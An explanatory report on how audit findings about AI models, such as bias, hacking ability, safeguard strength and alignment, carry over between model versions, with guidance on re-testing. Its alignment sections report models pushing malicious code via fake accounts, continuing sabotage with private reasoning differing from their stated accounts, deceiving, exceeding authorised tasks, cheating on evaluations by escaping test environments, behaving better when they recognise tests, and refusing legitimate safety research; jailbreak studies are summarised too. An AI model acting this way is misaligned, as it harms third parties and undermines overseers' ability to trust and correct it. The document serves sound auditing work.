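The best-known study of changing behaviour, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many readers took its first version as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, and their objections are still useful to anyone comparing two versions of a model.

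In the first edition of their paper, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, but every number in the test was prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers too. They found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither could really do the task. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, partly because the June version no longer worked through the steps when asked to.

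In March, 52% of GPT-4's programs ran as written, compared with 10% in June. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. With these marks removed, 70% of the June programs passed, up from 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to return only code. The change would still have caused a serious problem for a company whose software ran the answers automatically.

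Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost ability. They expected this pattern because companies at the time regularly fine-tuned a model but never repeated its pre-training. The share of opinion-survey questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 98% in March to 22% in June. It also answered fewer of the questions it was supposed to refuse (5%, down from 21%) and explained its refusals much less.

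An average score can change little while many individual answers change. GPT-4's score on a US medical licensing exam fell by only four points, but 12% of its answers were different. Some patients' questions would have gone from a right answer to a wrong one even if the total had stayed the same.

### Direction, size and form

Across these studies, the direction of a finding was most likely to last when the effect was large and many providers' models shared it. The preference for famous universities, the left-leaning answers and the flattery all persisted through several model changes. An organisation can reasonably assume that a new model has such a bias until a test shows otherwise. It shouldn't assume that a good result will carry over, because Qwen's disappeared with the next version. Weak effects and refusals gave much less reason to expect even the direction to last.

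The size of a bias was rarely stable enough across model versions to use in a rule with a threshold. Suppose a law protected graduates of less famous universities and required their funding rate to be at least four-fifths of the rate for graduates of more famous ones. DeepSeek V3.1 would have passed at 89%, and its successor would have failed at 63%. Both models favoured graduates of more famous universities, so a regulator who knew only the direction of the bias couldn't have told which model was legal.

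When a bias changes form, a test that measures only the old form can miss it. An audit of a hiring tool therefore needs to check who gets an interview as well as how the tool scores the people it selects. The vendor can still use the old audit to decide which biases to look for, but it needs new measurements to say how large they are.

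## Whether findings on abilities, safeguards and alignment carry over

Besides bias, safety auditors test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network, and whether its safeguards stop people from misusing it. They also test its alignment, meaning whether it does what people intend and respects the limits they set. In the evidence from 2026, a bad result on one version usually predicted how the next version would behave better than a good result did.

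### Dangerous abilities

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second. AISI took this as a sign that the gains weren't limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

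AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026) gives the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Completed runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
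|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't break into this network, but within eight weeks of releasing it, OpenAI was selling a model that could. The company had already delayed Astra by 10 August because the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the results don't show that either Astra model could break into a well-defended company's network.

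A finding that a model lacks an ability also depends on how long the tester lets the model run. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least six of its 11 runs, and a tester might have concluded that the network was safe from it.

A finding that a model has an ability is more likely to carry over. According to Constantin, AISI had finished its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra by 13 November. The version it tested probably wasn't exactly the one customers got, because OpenAI made last-minute changes before the launch. But a few days of changes are unlikely to have removed a skill the model showed in 12 runs out of 12, so a regulator can reasonably assume the released model has it too, behind whatever safeguards OpenAI applies.

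*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found a similar jump using real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on challenges Irregular had rated easy and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top tier. In a separate set of shorter tasks, Astra improved at finding and exploiting flaws but scored about the same as Sol on evasion (52%, against 51%). Some gaps in ability can therefore persist in a new generation, but an auditor cannot reliably predict which ones will.

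Abilities tend to persist because developers want each model to be better at programming and at long, difficult tasks, and hacking uses many of the same skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concludes that the previous generation already had the abilities found in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Clear cases of a successor losing a dangerous ability are hard to find. GPT-4's falling score on prime numbers in 2023, the best-known apparent loss of an ordinary ability, was mostly due to a change in how the model guessed. Smaller declines do happen. For example, each success cost about as much with GPT-5.6 Sol as with GPT-5.5, or slightly more. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which an agent's accumulated skills made it worse at finding information and completing tasks. A provider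 may also recommend a smaller, cheaper replacement, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, and the smaller model may well be unable to do everything the larger one did.

Developers can try to remove a dangerous ability through further training, but *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that change over time, warns that this may only suppress the visible behaviour. Traces of the ability can remain and resurface when somebody rewords the request or trains the model again. It is safer to assume that a successor has kept a dangerous ability until a determined tester has tried and failed to bring it out.

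### Safeguards against misuse

Safeguards often improve between generations, though old weaknesses tend to remain. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) tests the safety of coding agents, which are models that write and run software. It pairs each task with a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, and compares an older and a newer model on the same pairs over four runs.

Claude Opus 4.6 failed at least once on 403 of 719 pairs, and Opus 4.8 on 183. Opus 4.8 had no failures on 227 of the pairs where Opus 4.6 had failed, and it failed on only seven where Opus 4.6 had not. The other 176 pairs it failed on were ones where Opus 4.6 had failed too, so an auditor can start by testing for the older model's known weaknesses. Many of the remaining weaknesses were still serious. On those 176 pairs, the average share of failed runs fell only from 95% to 77%. On the 465 of 812 pairs where both GPT-5.5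 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, the average fell from 94% to 89%.

A minor release can undo an improvement. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Claude models with an automated attacker. Resistance to the attacks rose markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then fell most of the way back in Fable 5.1. The main weaknesses also changed, as Opus 4.8 did worst on operational and technical requests and Fable 5 on requests for information. An operator that upgraded from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and kept the old assessment would have overestimated its protection, and would have had no reason to suspect this from the version number.

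*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found a similarly uneven pattern in Google's Gemma models. Automated attacks produced harmful content 19% of the time with Gemma 2, 34% with Gemma 3 and 12% with Gemma 4. The study repeated its search only three times per model, so the models' ranking is more reliable than the percentages. In Gemma 4, the weakness on cybercrime that had dominated in earlier generations nearly disappeared, but the weakness on misinformation remained.

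Attacks that worked on one Gemma generation produced harmful content in another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. The study developed these attacks against one model at a time. *V³AST-Bench* instead gave both generations of coding agents the same prepared tasks, and almost all the newer models' weaknesses were old ones. Both findings can hold because a successor can remain weak at the same kind of task even if the exact wording that defeated its predecessor stops working. An operator that only replays old attacks may therefore pass a model that new attacks could quickly defeat.

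*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 known ways of getting round safeguards on 12 Llama and GPT models. The attacks generally worked less well on newer models, especially within the same family. Developers can study known attacks and train against them, so this is weaker evidence about unpublished attacks. *JailMeter* also found that larger models carry out complicated requests better once an attack has succeeded. A new version could therefore resist attacks as often as the old one but do more harm when it fails.

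How a model treats ordinary requests seems to carry over better than its resistance to a determined attacker. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that models differed more between families than between generations of one family. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, the rate of needless refusals rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found large differences between families, and newer models tended to be safer. A deployer choosing between suppliers can learn something from a family's record, but it still needs to test the model it buys.

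Fine-tuning can take little computing power and still invalidate a finding about a model's safeguards. Pu and colleagues note that even harmless training examples can weaken a model's safety. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes how a narrow update can change what a model refuses on subjects the update wasn't meant to affect, and how combining several fine-tuned components can remove a protection that testers found in each one. If a retailer trains a model on its product catalogue, the provider's published refusal rates no longer describe the retailer's copy.

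Providers sometimes weaken refusals on purpose. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that the company built GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted security researchers and trained it to refuse less often on some high-risk tasks. Despite the similar names, findings about how often one model refuses are of little use for predicting how often the other will.

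Weaknesses can also pass from version to version through written instructions. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with Hyperagents, a system that rewrites its own agents to improve their scores. Researchers planted tasks that rewarded agents for not checking whether a website was genuine. The system added a standing instruction to skip the check, which later versions inherited. Those versions kept writing insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of development on clean tasks. A tester who looked only at the latest round would have found nothing wrong with it.

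Providers publish some of the evidence that deployers need. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that six of nine providers compare the safety of successive releases. Google, for example, reported how refusals changed between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Deployers can reasonably check these comparisons for a sudden drop in safety, but the comparisons come from the company selling the upgrade and can't cover a customer's own fine-tuned copy.

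### Alignment: better in some successors, worse in others

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) stated in October that the attack had caused no real-world harm.

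In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) created 100 simulated exercises to measure how often models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody who had nothing to do with the task. Each model began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the exercise by permitted means.

| Developer | Results, from oldest model to newest |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol: 7%. GPT-6 Astra: 32% |
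| Anthropic | Opus 4.8: 8%. Mythos 5: 60%. Opus 5: 1%. Mythos 5.1: 0.3%. Opus 5.5: 0% |

OpenAI's models got worse with each generation, while Anthropic's got much worse and then much better. GPT-5.5's perfect score would have been a poor basis for trusting GPT-6 Astra. When GPT-5.5 held back, the reasons it wrote down were mostly practical obstacles, such as expecting the attack to fail, rather than the harm the attack would do. A more capable successor can overcome those obstacles, so an alignment finding may stop holding as a model's abilities grow, even if its willingness to misbehave hasn't changed.

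The results also depended on where the test began. In a second experiment, the researchers resumed the original incident just as the model was about to submit the malicious code. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, which had attacked in at most 1% of the simulated exercises, now frequently continued the attack, under conditions in which they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. Of the seven models in this experiment, only Opus 5.5 did not continue the attack. The near-zero rates in the first experiment therefore apply to models that start from a fairly clean position, and an agent that works for days may not stay in one.

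AISI's earlier study *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* found both improvement and regression among Claude models that Anthropic developed only months apart. Testers placed four models in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company, and none of them began to sabotage the work. When the testers gave each model a history in which an assistant had already begun a sabotage attempt, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

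In 65% of Mythos Preview's continued attempts, its private reasoning differed from the account it gave the user, compared with 5% to 8% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported that earlier Claude models often refused to help with legitimate safety research. Such refusals had almost disappeared in Mythos Preview. A single alignment score would have hidden that the model did worse than earlier ones on the first measure and better on the second.

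OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters relayed the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), along with the Wall Street Journal's account that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol came out the day after that report and GPT-6.1 Terra four weeks later, so customers couldn't judge a model's alignment from the version number 6.1. The decision to shelve Astra is good evidence that a developer can't count on the next version to be at least as well behaved. It also suggests that testing before release can work, at least when the company is willing to act on a bad result.

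Some of the variation probably comes from how developers train for good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several training methods on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

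An auditor who sees a new version score much better on an old alignment test should ask whether the developer trained on similar cases. If it did, the score may have improved without much change in how the model behaves elsewhere. The auditor can check with a different test, preferably one the developer hasn't seen.

Cheating on evaluations does seem to be common to frontier models as a class. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found such attempts in cybersecurity evaluations. As with bias, the general tendency was more predictable than its form, which depended on the developer. GPT-5 models mostly searched the internet or attacked other systems, while Claude models got around the restrictions of their test environment.

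### When a model recognises the test

A tester wants to know how a model behaves in real use, but a model that realises it is in a test may behave better than usual. Suppose it misbehaves in a share *a* of the situations it takes to be real and in a share *b* of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share *r* of the test scenarios, the tester will measure a rate of

(1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *b*.

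If a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does, then recognising 90% of the test scenarios will bring its measured misbehaviour rate down to 1%. A model that recognises none of them and misbehaves 1% of the time gets the same score, but the first model is ten times as likely to misbehave in real use. If a new version recognises more tests than the last, its measured rate can fall even though it misbehaves just as often when it does not recognise one.

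The improvement in Anthropic's models is hard to interpret because the possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs but far more often in those of later Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the lower attack rates to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree on how much of the improvement came from training, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

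Recognition probably doesn't explain all of the fall. If Opus 5 were as prone to attack as Mythos 5 when it suspected nothing, it would have had to recognise more than 98% of the scenarios to bring its rate down to 1%. But if it attacked in only 10% of the scenarios it didn't recognise, recognising 90% would be enough. Alignment has probably improved too, but these tests can't measure by how much.

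The tester also can't determine *r* from the model's written reasoning alone. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it said it was an alignment test 45% of the time, although it had rarely mentioned the idea while working. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, so the true value of *r* could be between the rate in the written reasoning and 45%, or outside that range.

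A different suspicion, that the surroundings are fake, can push the result the other way, because a model may attack if it expects nobody to get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 32% might therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet, and some of the apparent decline since Sol could come from greater suspicion. Astra's attacks were still outside its assigned task. A model can also be wrong that a situation is fake, as Mythos 5 was in July when it told itself that the real maintainer was a simulated character.

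Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model may have guessed the purpose of the test. Testers comparing versions should at least report how often each version said it suspected a test. Comparing only the runs in which neither version did so helps a little, but those runs may come from unusually simple scenarios.

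More realistic tests are a better remedy, though they can go out of date too. The models in the study by Souly and colleagues couldn't reliably tell the test scenarios from real use, but all four models in AISI's next round could when prompted.

### One trained model or the recipe behind it

A developer that trains a model twice in the same way won't get the same model, because training includes random choices, such as the order in which the model sees its examples. A number called the seed determines these choices. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) calls everything except the seed the recipe: the starting model, the data, the procedure and its settings, and the software. A test of one trained model therefore covers only one of the models that its recipe could produce.

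They measured how much the draw matters by training models to detect made-up answers to questions. They combined nine starting models with four amounts of training data to make 36 recipes, and ran each recipe 59 times, for 2,124 runs in total. They counted a run as a failure if the resulting model scored below 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

With one recipe, most runs scored about 97%, but 12 of the 59 failed, several with scores close to guessing. The average was 88%, a score that almost none of the models got. Of the 27 recipes whose average cleared the 70% bar, 15 failed in more than one run in ten. Developers rarely publish this information. Choi and colleagues looked at 300 fine-tuned models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found results from more than one run for three of them and a failure rate for none.

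A recipe's reliability may not carry over when the data changes. The recipe for a small model called BERT-base never failed in 59 runs on the original questions, but when the researchers applied the same procedure to conversations, 20 of 29 runs failed. They define a recipe to include its data, so they count this as a different recipe.

The distinction affects how much an organisation can rely on an old finding. A deployer that keeps using one fixed snapshot needs to know only about that model. But if a retailer retrains its hiring tool on recent applications every month, and its recipe fails in one run out of five, there is only about a 7% chance that all 12 versions in a year will work. A good result in January is evidence about January's model, so the retailer must either check every new version or find out how often the recipe fails.

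Choi and colleagues suggest that developers publish a recipe card stating the pass mark, the number of runs and how many failed, including those the developer discarded. Such a card could fit existing law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the accuracy users can expect, and when a provider retrains its system, Choi and colleagues read this as a claim about the recipe. In the US, the maker of a medical device could state in its change plan how often retraining is likely to meet the acceptance criteria. To verify the figure, an outside auditor would need the recipe and the training data, which is much more access than most auditors get.

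For a small model, 59 runs took between seven minutes and 2.6 hours. No developer will train a frontier model 59 times, so almost everything outsiders know about such models comes from one run of each recipe. The developer also changes the recipe between generations. The fall in attacks from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 could reflect a better recipe, in which case later models should benefit, or it could partly be luck. Experiments like those in *Teaching Claude Why* help separate these explanations, because the researchers deliberately change the training method and measure the effect.

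Choi and colleagues studied whether a narrow classifier worked at all, and alignment may vary more or less than that. There is some reason to expect safeguards to vary. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained in the same way can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. This may partly explain why so few attacks carried over between Gemma generations.

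*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that testers can often reuse task definitions and scoring methods after a new release, but that they need new evidence for claims about a model's output once the model has changed materially. If models change too fast for anyone to gather that evidence, the old result still doesn't apply by default, and the proposed use may be impractical.

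| Finding about the current version | Safe inference about the next version | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It has a dangerous ability. | Assume the ability remains until a determined tester fails to find it. | Strong for hacking, thinner for other abilities |
| It lacks a dangerous ability. | None. The next model may have it within weeks. | Strong for hacking: no successful runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra |
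| Its safeguards resisted attack. | None, even for a minor release. | Moderate: reversals in Claude and Gemma models |
| Its safeguards failed on a kind of task. | The same kind of task may still be a weakness, so test it first. | Moderate: matched comparisons of coding agents |
| One particular attack worked. | Little. The wording may fail while the underlying weakness remains. | Weak: one study of Gemma models with three repetitions |
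| The base model refused harmful requests. | None for a fine-tuned copy. | Moderate: surveys of earlier experiments, and a model that OpenAI trained to refuse less |
| It misbehaved in an alignment test. | Assume it could happen again until a realistic test suggests otherwise. | Moderate: later Claude models did much better but recognised tests more often |
| It behaved well in an alignment test. | None, especially if the next model is more capable. | Moderate: worsening results from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra |
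| One training run passed. | A rerun may fail. Check each new model or measure the recipe's failure rate. | Strong for small classifiers, untested for frontier models |

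## Planning the re-test of a new version

Suppose the provider of the homework app's model announces a replacement, and the app's operator has 60 days to find out whether the app will still meet its rules. The operator should start by listing each claim it made for the old version and marking those the change could affect. Repeating every old test would waste time on claims that don't depend on the model.

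### Sorting the old claims

The claim "The app is safe for teenagers" is too vague to sort. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* recommends recording five details for each claim: the system tested, the cases covered, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The operator might write that in January 2026 the app, with memory on, offered crisis help in at least 99% of English and Spanish conversations with signs of risk. An update that changes any of those details, or an assumption behind them, reopens the claim.

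| Claim about the old version | Could a new model affect it? | Reuse | Test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app offers crisis help when a student shows signs of risk. | Yes | The rule, test conversations and grading instructions | The app's answers |
| The app gives the right helpline number. | Partly. The stored list is the same, but the model may not use it. | The check of the list | The numbers the app displays |
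| Children under 13 can't open an account without a parent's consent. | No | The whole finding | Nothing |
| Staff catch 90% of the app's mistakes in the conversations they review. | Yes | The review procedure | The catch rate, using the new model's mistakes |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong, because the staff haven't changed. In the same paper's example from legal research, a weaker system invents citations that any lawyer would catch, while a stronger one leaves out an important case, which is much harder to notice. The old catch rate could therefore be too high for the new model, even if that model makes fewer mistakes.

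The operator can keep its task definitions, scoring rules, rules for which cases count, and any reference answers that experts wrote without seeing the model's output. How much of the remaining work it repeats should depend on the stakes and on what the provider discloses. If the provider won't say what changed, the operator should assume the change affects every claim that depends on the model.

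Published results are harder to reuse. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 of them and found that 96.5% of the scores they tracked lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Such scores can help an operator decide what to test, but they are rarely suitable as a baseline.

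### When the EU accepts evidence about an older model

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets formal conditions under which a developer may rely on earlier evidence by treating a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks. The rule is in the safety chapter, which, according to the European Commission, concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

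The reference model must have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have its report. A model that was already on the market when the chapter came out in July 2025 can qualify without meeting either condition. In both cases, the developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models.

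The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to lead to harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

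A developer whose model qualifies can skip independent external evaluation for that risk, and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to study the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates. The developer still has to justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

Few flagship models will qualify, because developers build them to score higher than their predecessors. GPT-6 Astra broke into a test network that GPT-5.6 Sol could not, so it could hardly count as similarly safe for cyberattacks. The provision is better suited to a cheaper model or a minor update. Even for those, the benchmark condition reveals little about safeguards, and the last condition depends on what the developer knows. Fable 5.1 was less resistant to attacks than Fable 5 in one set of tests, and a developer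 that compared only ability scores could have missed the difference. The Code requires a wider safety margin where information is uncertain, but it would be better to explicitly require developers to test both versions' safeguards by attacking them.

If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. In 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and two successors within six months.

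### How many cases to test

The operator should re-test the claims it has reopened on a fixed regression set (the same cases it gave the old version) and on fresh cases that neither version has seen. The number of cases depends on the question.

| Question | Cases needed | Standard of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the failure rate below about 0.1%? | 3,000, with no failures | 95% confidence |
| Has the failure rate doubled from 1% to 2%? | About 2,300 per version | Two-sided 5% test, 80% power |
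| Has a 1% failure rate risen by less than half a point? | About 4,900 per version | One-sided 5% test, 80% power |

The first row is the limit from the self-harm rule. A shortcut gives the same result: after *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The trials have to be independent. If the operator wrote 100 conversations and reworded each one 30 times, it would have 3,000 trials, but the limit could be closer to 3% (3/100) than to 0.1% (3/3,000).

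To detect a doubling, the operator needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

cases per version. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (the test's power). The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the 0.01 at the end is the difference to detect.

Before an upgrade, the more useful question is whether the new version is acceptably close to the old one. A non-inferiority test answers it by trying to rule out a decline larger than a margin chosen in advance. For a margin of half a percentage point, the operator needs

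(1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 4,900

cases per version, assuming the true rates are equal. Halving the margin would quadruple the number. The margin is a decision about harm, which a statistician can't make alone. If students have 20,000 conversations with signs of risk in a year, half a point means up to 100 more in which the app offers no crisis help.

An ordinary significance test can't replace this. Suppose the operator tests 300 conversations on each version, and crisis help is missing from three of the old answers and six of the new. The difference isn't significant, mostly because the operator tested too few cases, but somebody may misreport this as evidence that the versions perform equally well. The 95% interval runs from an improvement of about one percentage point to a decline of nearly three, and a test this small had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting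 a doubling of the failure rate.

This mistake is common among developers who release compressed models, which store their weights less precisely so that they cost less to run. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had stated a margin in advance. The choice of margin can decide the result. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI mathematics tutors, compared two set-ups whose success rates differed by 2.1 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to +6.2. The set-ups count as equivalent with a margin of ten points but not five.

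The operator should also decide beforehand which statistical test to use. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes two models that, on the same data, differed significantly under one standard test (p = 0.049) but not under another (p = 0.054).

### Comparing the same cases on both versions

The operator can often use fewer cases by testing both versions on the same ones and comparing each pair of results. Here are invented results for 3,000 conversations in which the app should have offered crisis help.

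| | New version offered help | New version didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Old version offered help | 2,958 | 18 |
| Old version didn't | 16 | 8 |

The old version failed 24 times and the new one 26 times, a rise of less than 0.1 percentage points. The uncertainty in that rise comes from the 34 conversations whose outcome changed, because the rest cancel out. With 95% confidence the true rise is below 0.4 points, so the new version passes a test that allows a rise of up to half a point.

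For a paired test, the operator replaces 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 in the non-inferiority formula with the share of cases whose outcome changes between versions. If that share is 1%, the test needs about 2,500 conversations instead of 4,900. The operator can't know this share in advance and should estimate it from a pilot or an earlier update. The formula gives the full 80% power for the one-sided question here, but only about 60% for the two-sided equivalence test that Singh uses it for.

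The share of answers that change is worth reporting separately from accuracy. In 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, Singh found that this share was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. Replacing a model entirely would presumably change more answers than compressing it does.

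The 18 new failures therefore need a closer look. Suppose 300 of the conversations were in Spanish, and 13 of the new failures were among them. The Spanish failure rate has risen from 1% to 5%, while the English rate has fallen from 0.8% to 0.4%. The overall average does not show this change. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same problem in simulated monitoring: when quality fell mildly in only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, while one that tracked each topic separately did.

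Each important group therefore needs its own limit and enough cases to check it. The eight conversations in which both versions failed also need attention. They count as no change when the versions are compared, but the students still got no help.

### When the AI judge changes

A provider can also replace the AI model that grades the answers, known as an AI judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), three pairs of older and newer judges scored the same research proposals. The newer Qwen judge was more lenient. The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific comment on each one. For users who picked the top 30%, 59% of the selection would have changed.

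The remedy depends on how the new judge's grading differs from the old one's. If the new judge is only stricter or more lenient, the operator can adjust the scores. If it ranks answers differently, the operator has to grade the old answers again. If it can no longer tell good answers from bad, the operator shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 gradings to find out which of these has happened. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the check also gave sensible results on two later pairs of judges.

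Li distinguishes a changed judge from a changed app by using a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. The current judge regrades them repeatedly, and since the answers never change, any shift in their scores has to come from the judge. This method detected a real switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. Li also tried a common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, which raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. An operator that checks its app every day therefore needs a test designed for repeated checks.

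An unchanged judge can become less reliable when the cases change, for example because students start using new slang. *PromptOps* (2026) includes this in its definition of judge drift. People therefore need to grade some recent answers as well as the fixed set.

The judge's instructions matter as much as its version. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of medical note-taking software in which changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9% to 79%. The paper also reports that judges were little better than chance at detecting facts missing from a note. This is a serious problem for the homework app, because its judge must notice when an answer leaves out crisis help. Detection partly recovered when the judge checked each fact separately, so the operator should ask the judge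 whether an answer contains a helpline number, not whether it is "complete".

Because the operator saved the old version's answers, it can have the same judge grade both versions' answers, which removes most of the effect of differences in strictness between judges. Experts should then review every failure the judge reports and a random sample of the answers it passes.

### Familiar questions and rare harms

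A new version's score can also rise because its developer trained it on the test questions or on similar cases. Under the Code of Practice, developers promise not to train on outside evaluators' test runs without permission, but this promise doesn't cover an ordinary customer's tests.

Fresh cases help reveal both problems, provided the operator runs the old version on them too. Suppose the old version failed 5% of the fixed cases and 5% of the fresh ones, so the two sets are about equally hard. If the new version fails 1% of the fixed cases and 4% of the fresh ones, most of the improvement on the fixed cases probably comes from familiarity with them, and the operator should rely on the 4%.

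The operator can also spoil the test by rewriting the app's instructions until the app passes the fixed set of cases. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend basing the release decision on sealed cases that were not used in development, with graders who don't know which version wrote each answer.

Some failures are too rare to find in a random sample of any practical size. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million conversations would take about three million conversations without a failure. The operator can test fewer if it knows which conversations are risky. If one conversation in 1,000 involves suicide, and the failure happens only there, the operator needs to show that the failure rate in those conversations is below one in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 of them without a failure. But this misses failures in conversations that nobody thought were risky. To guard against those, the operator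 will also have to restrict what the app may do and monitor it in use.

### Making the decision and paying for it

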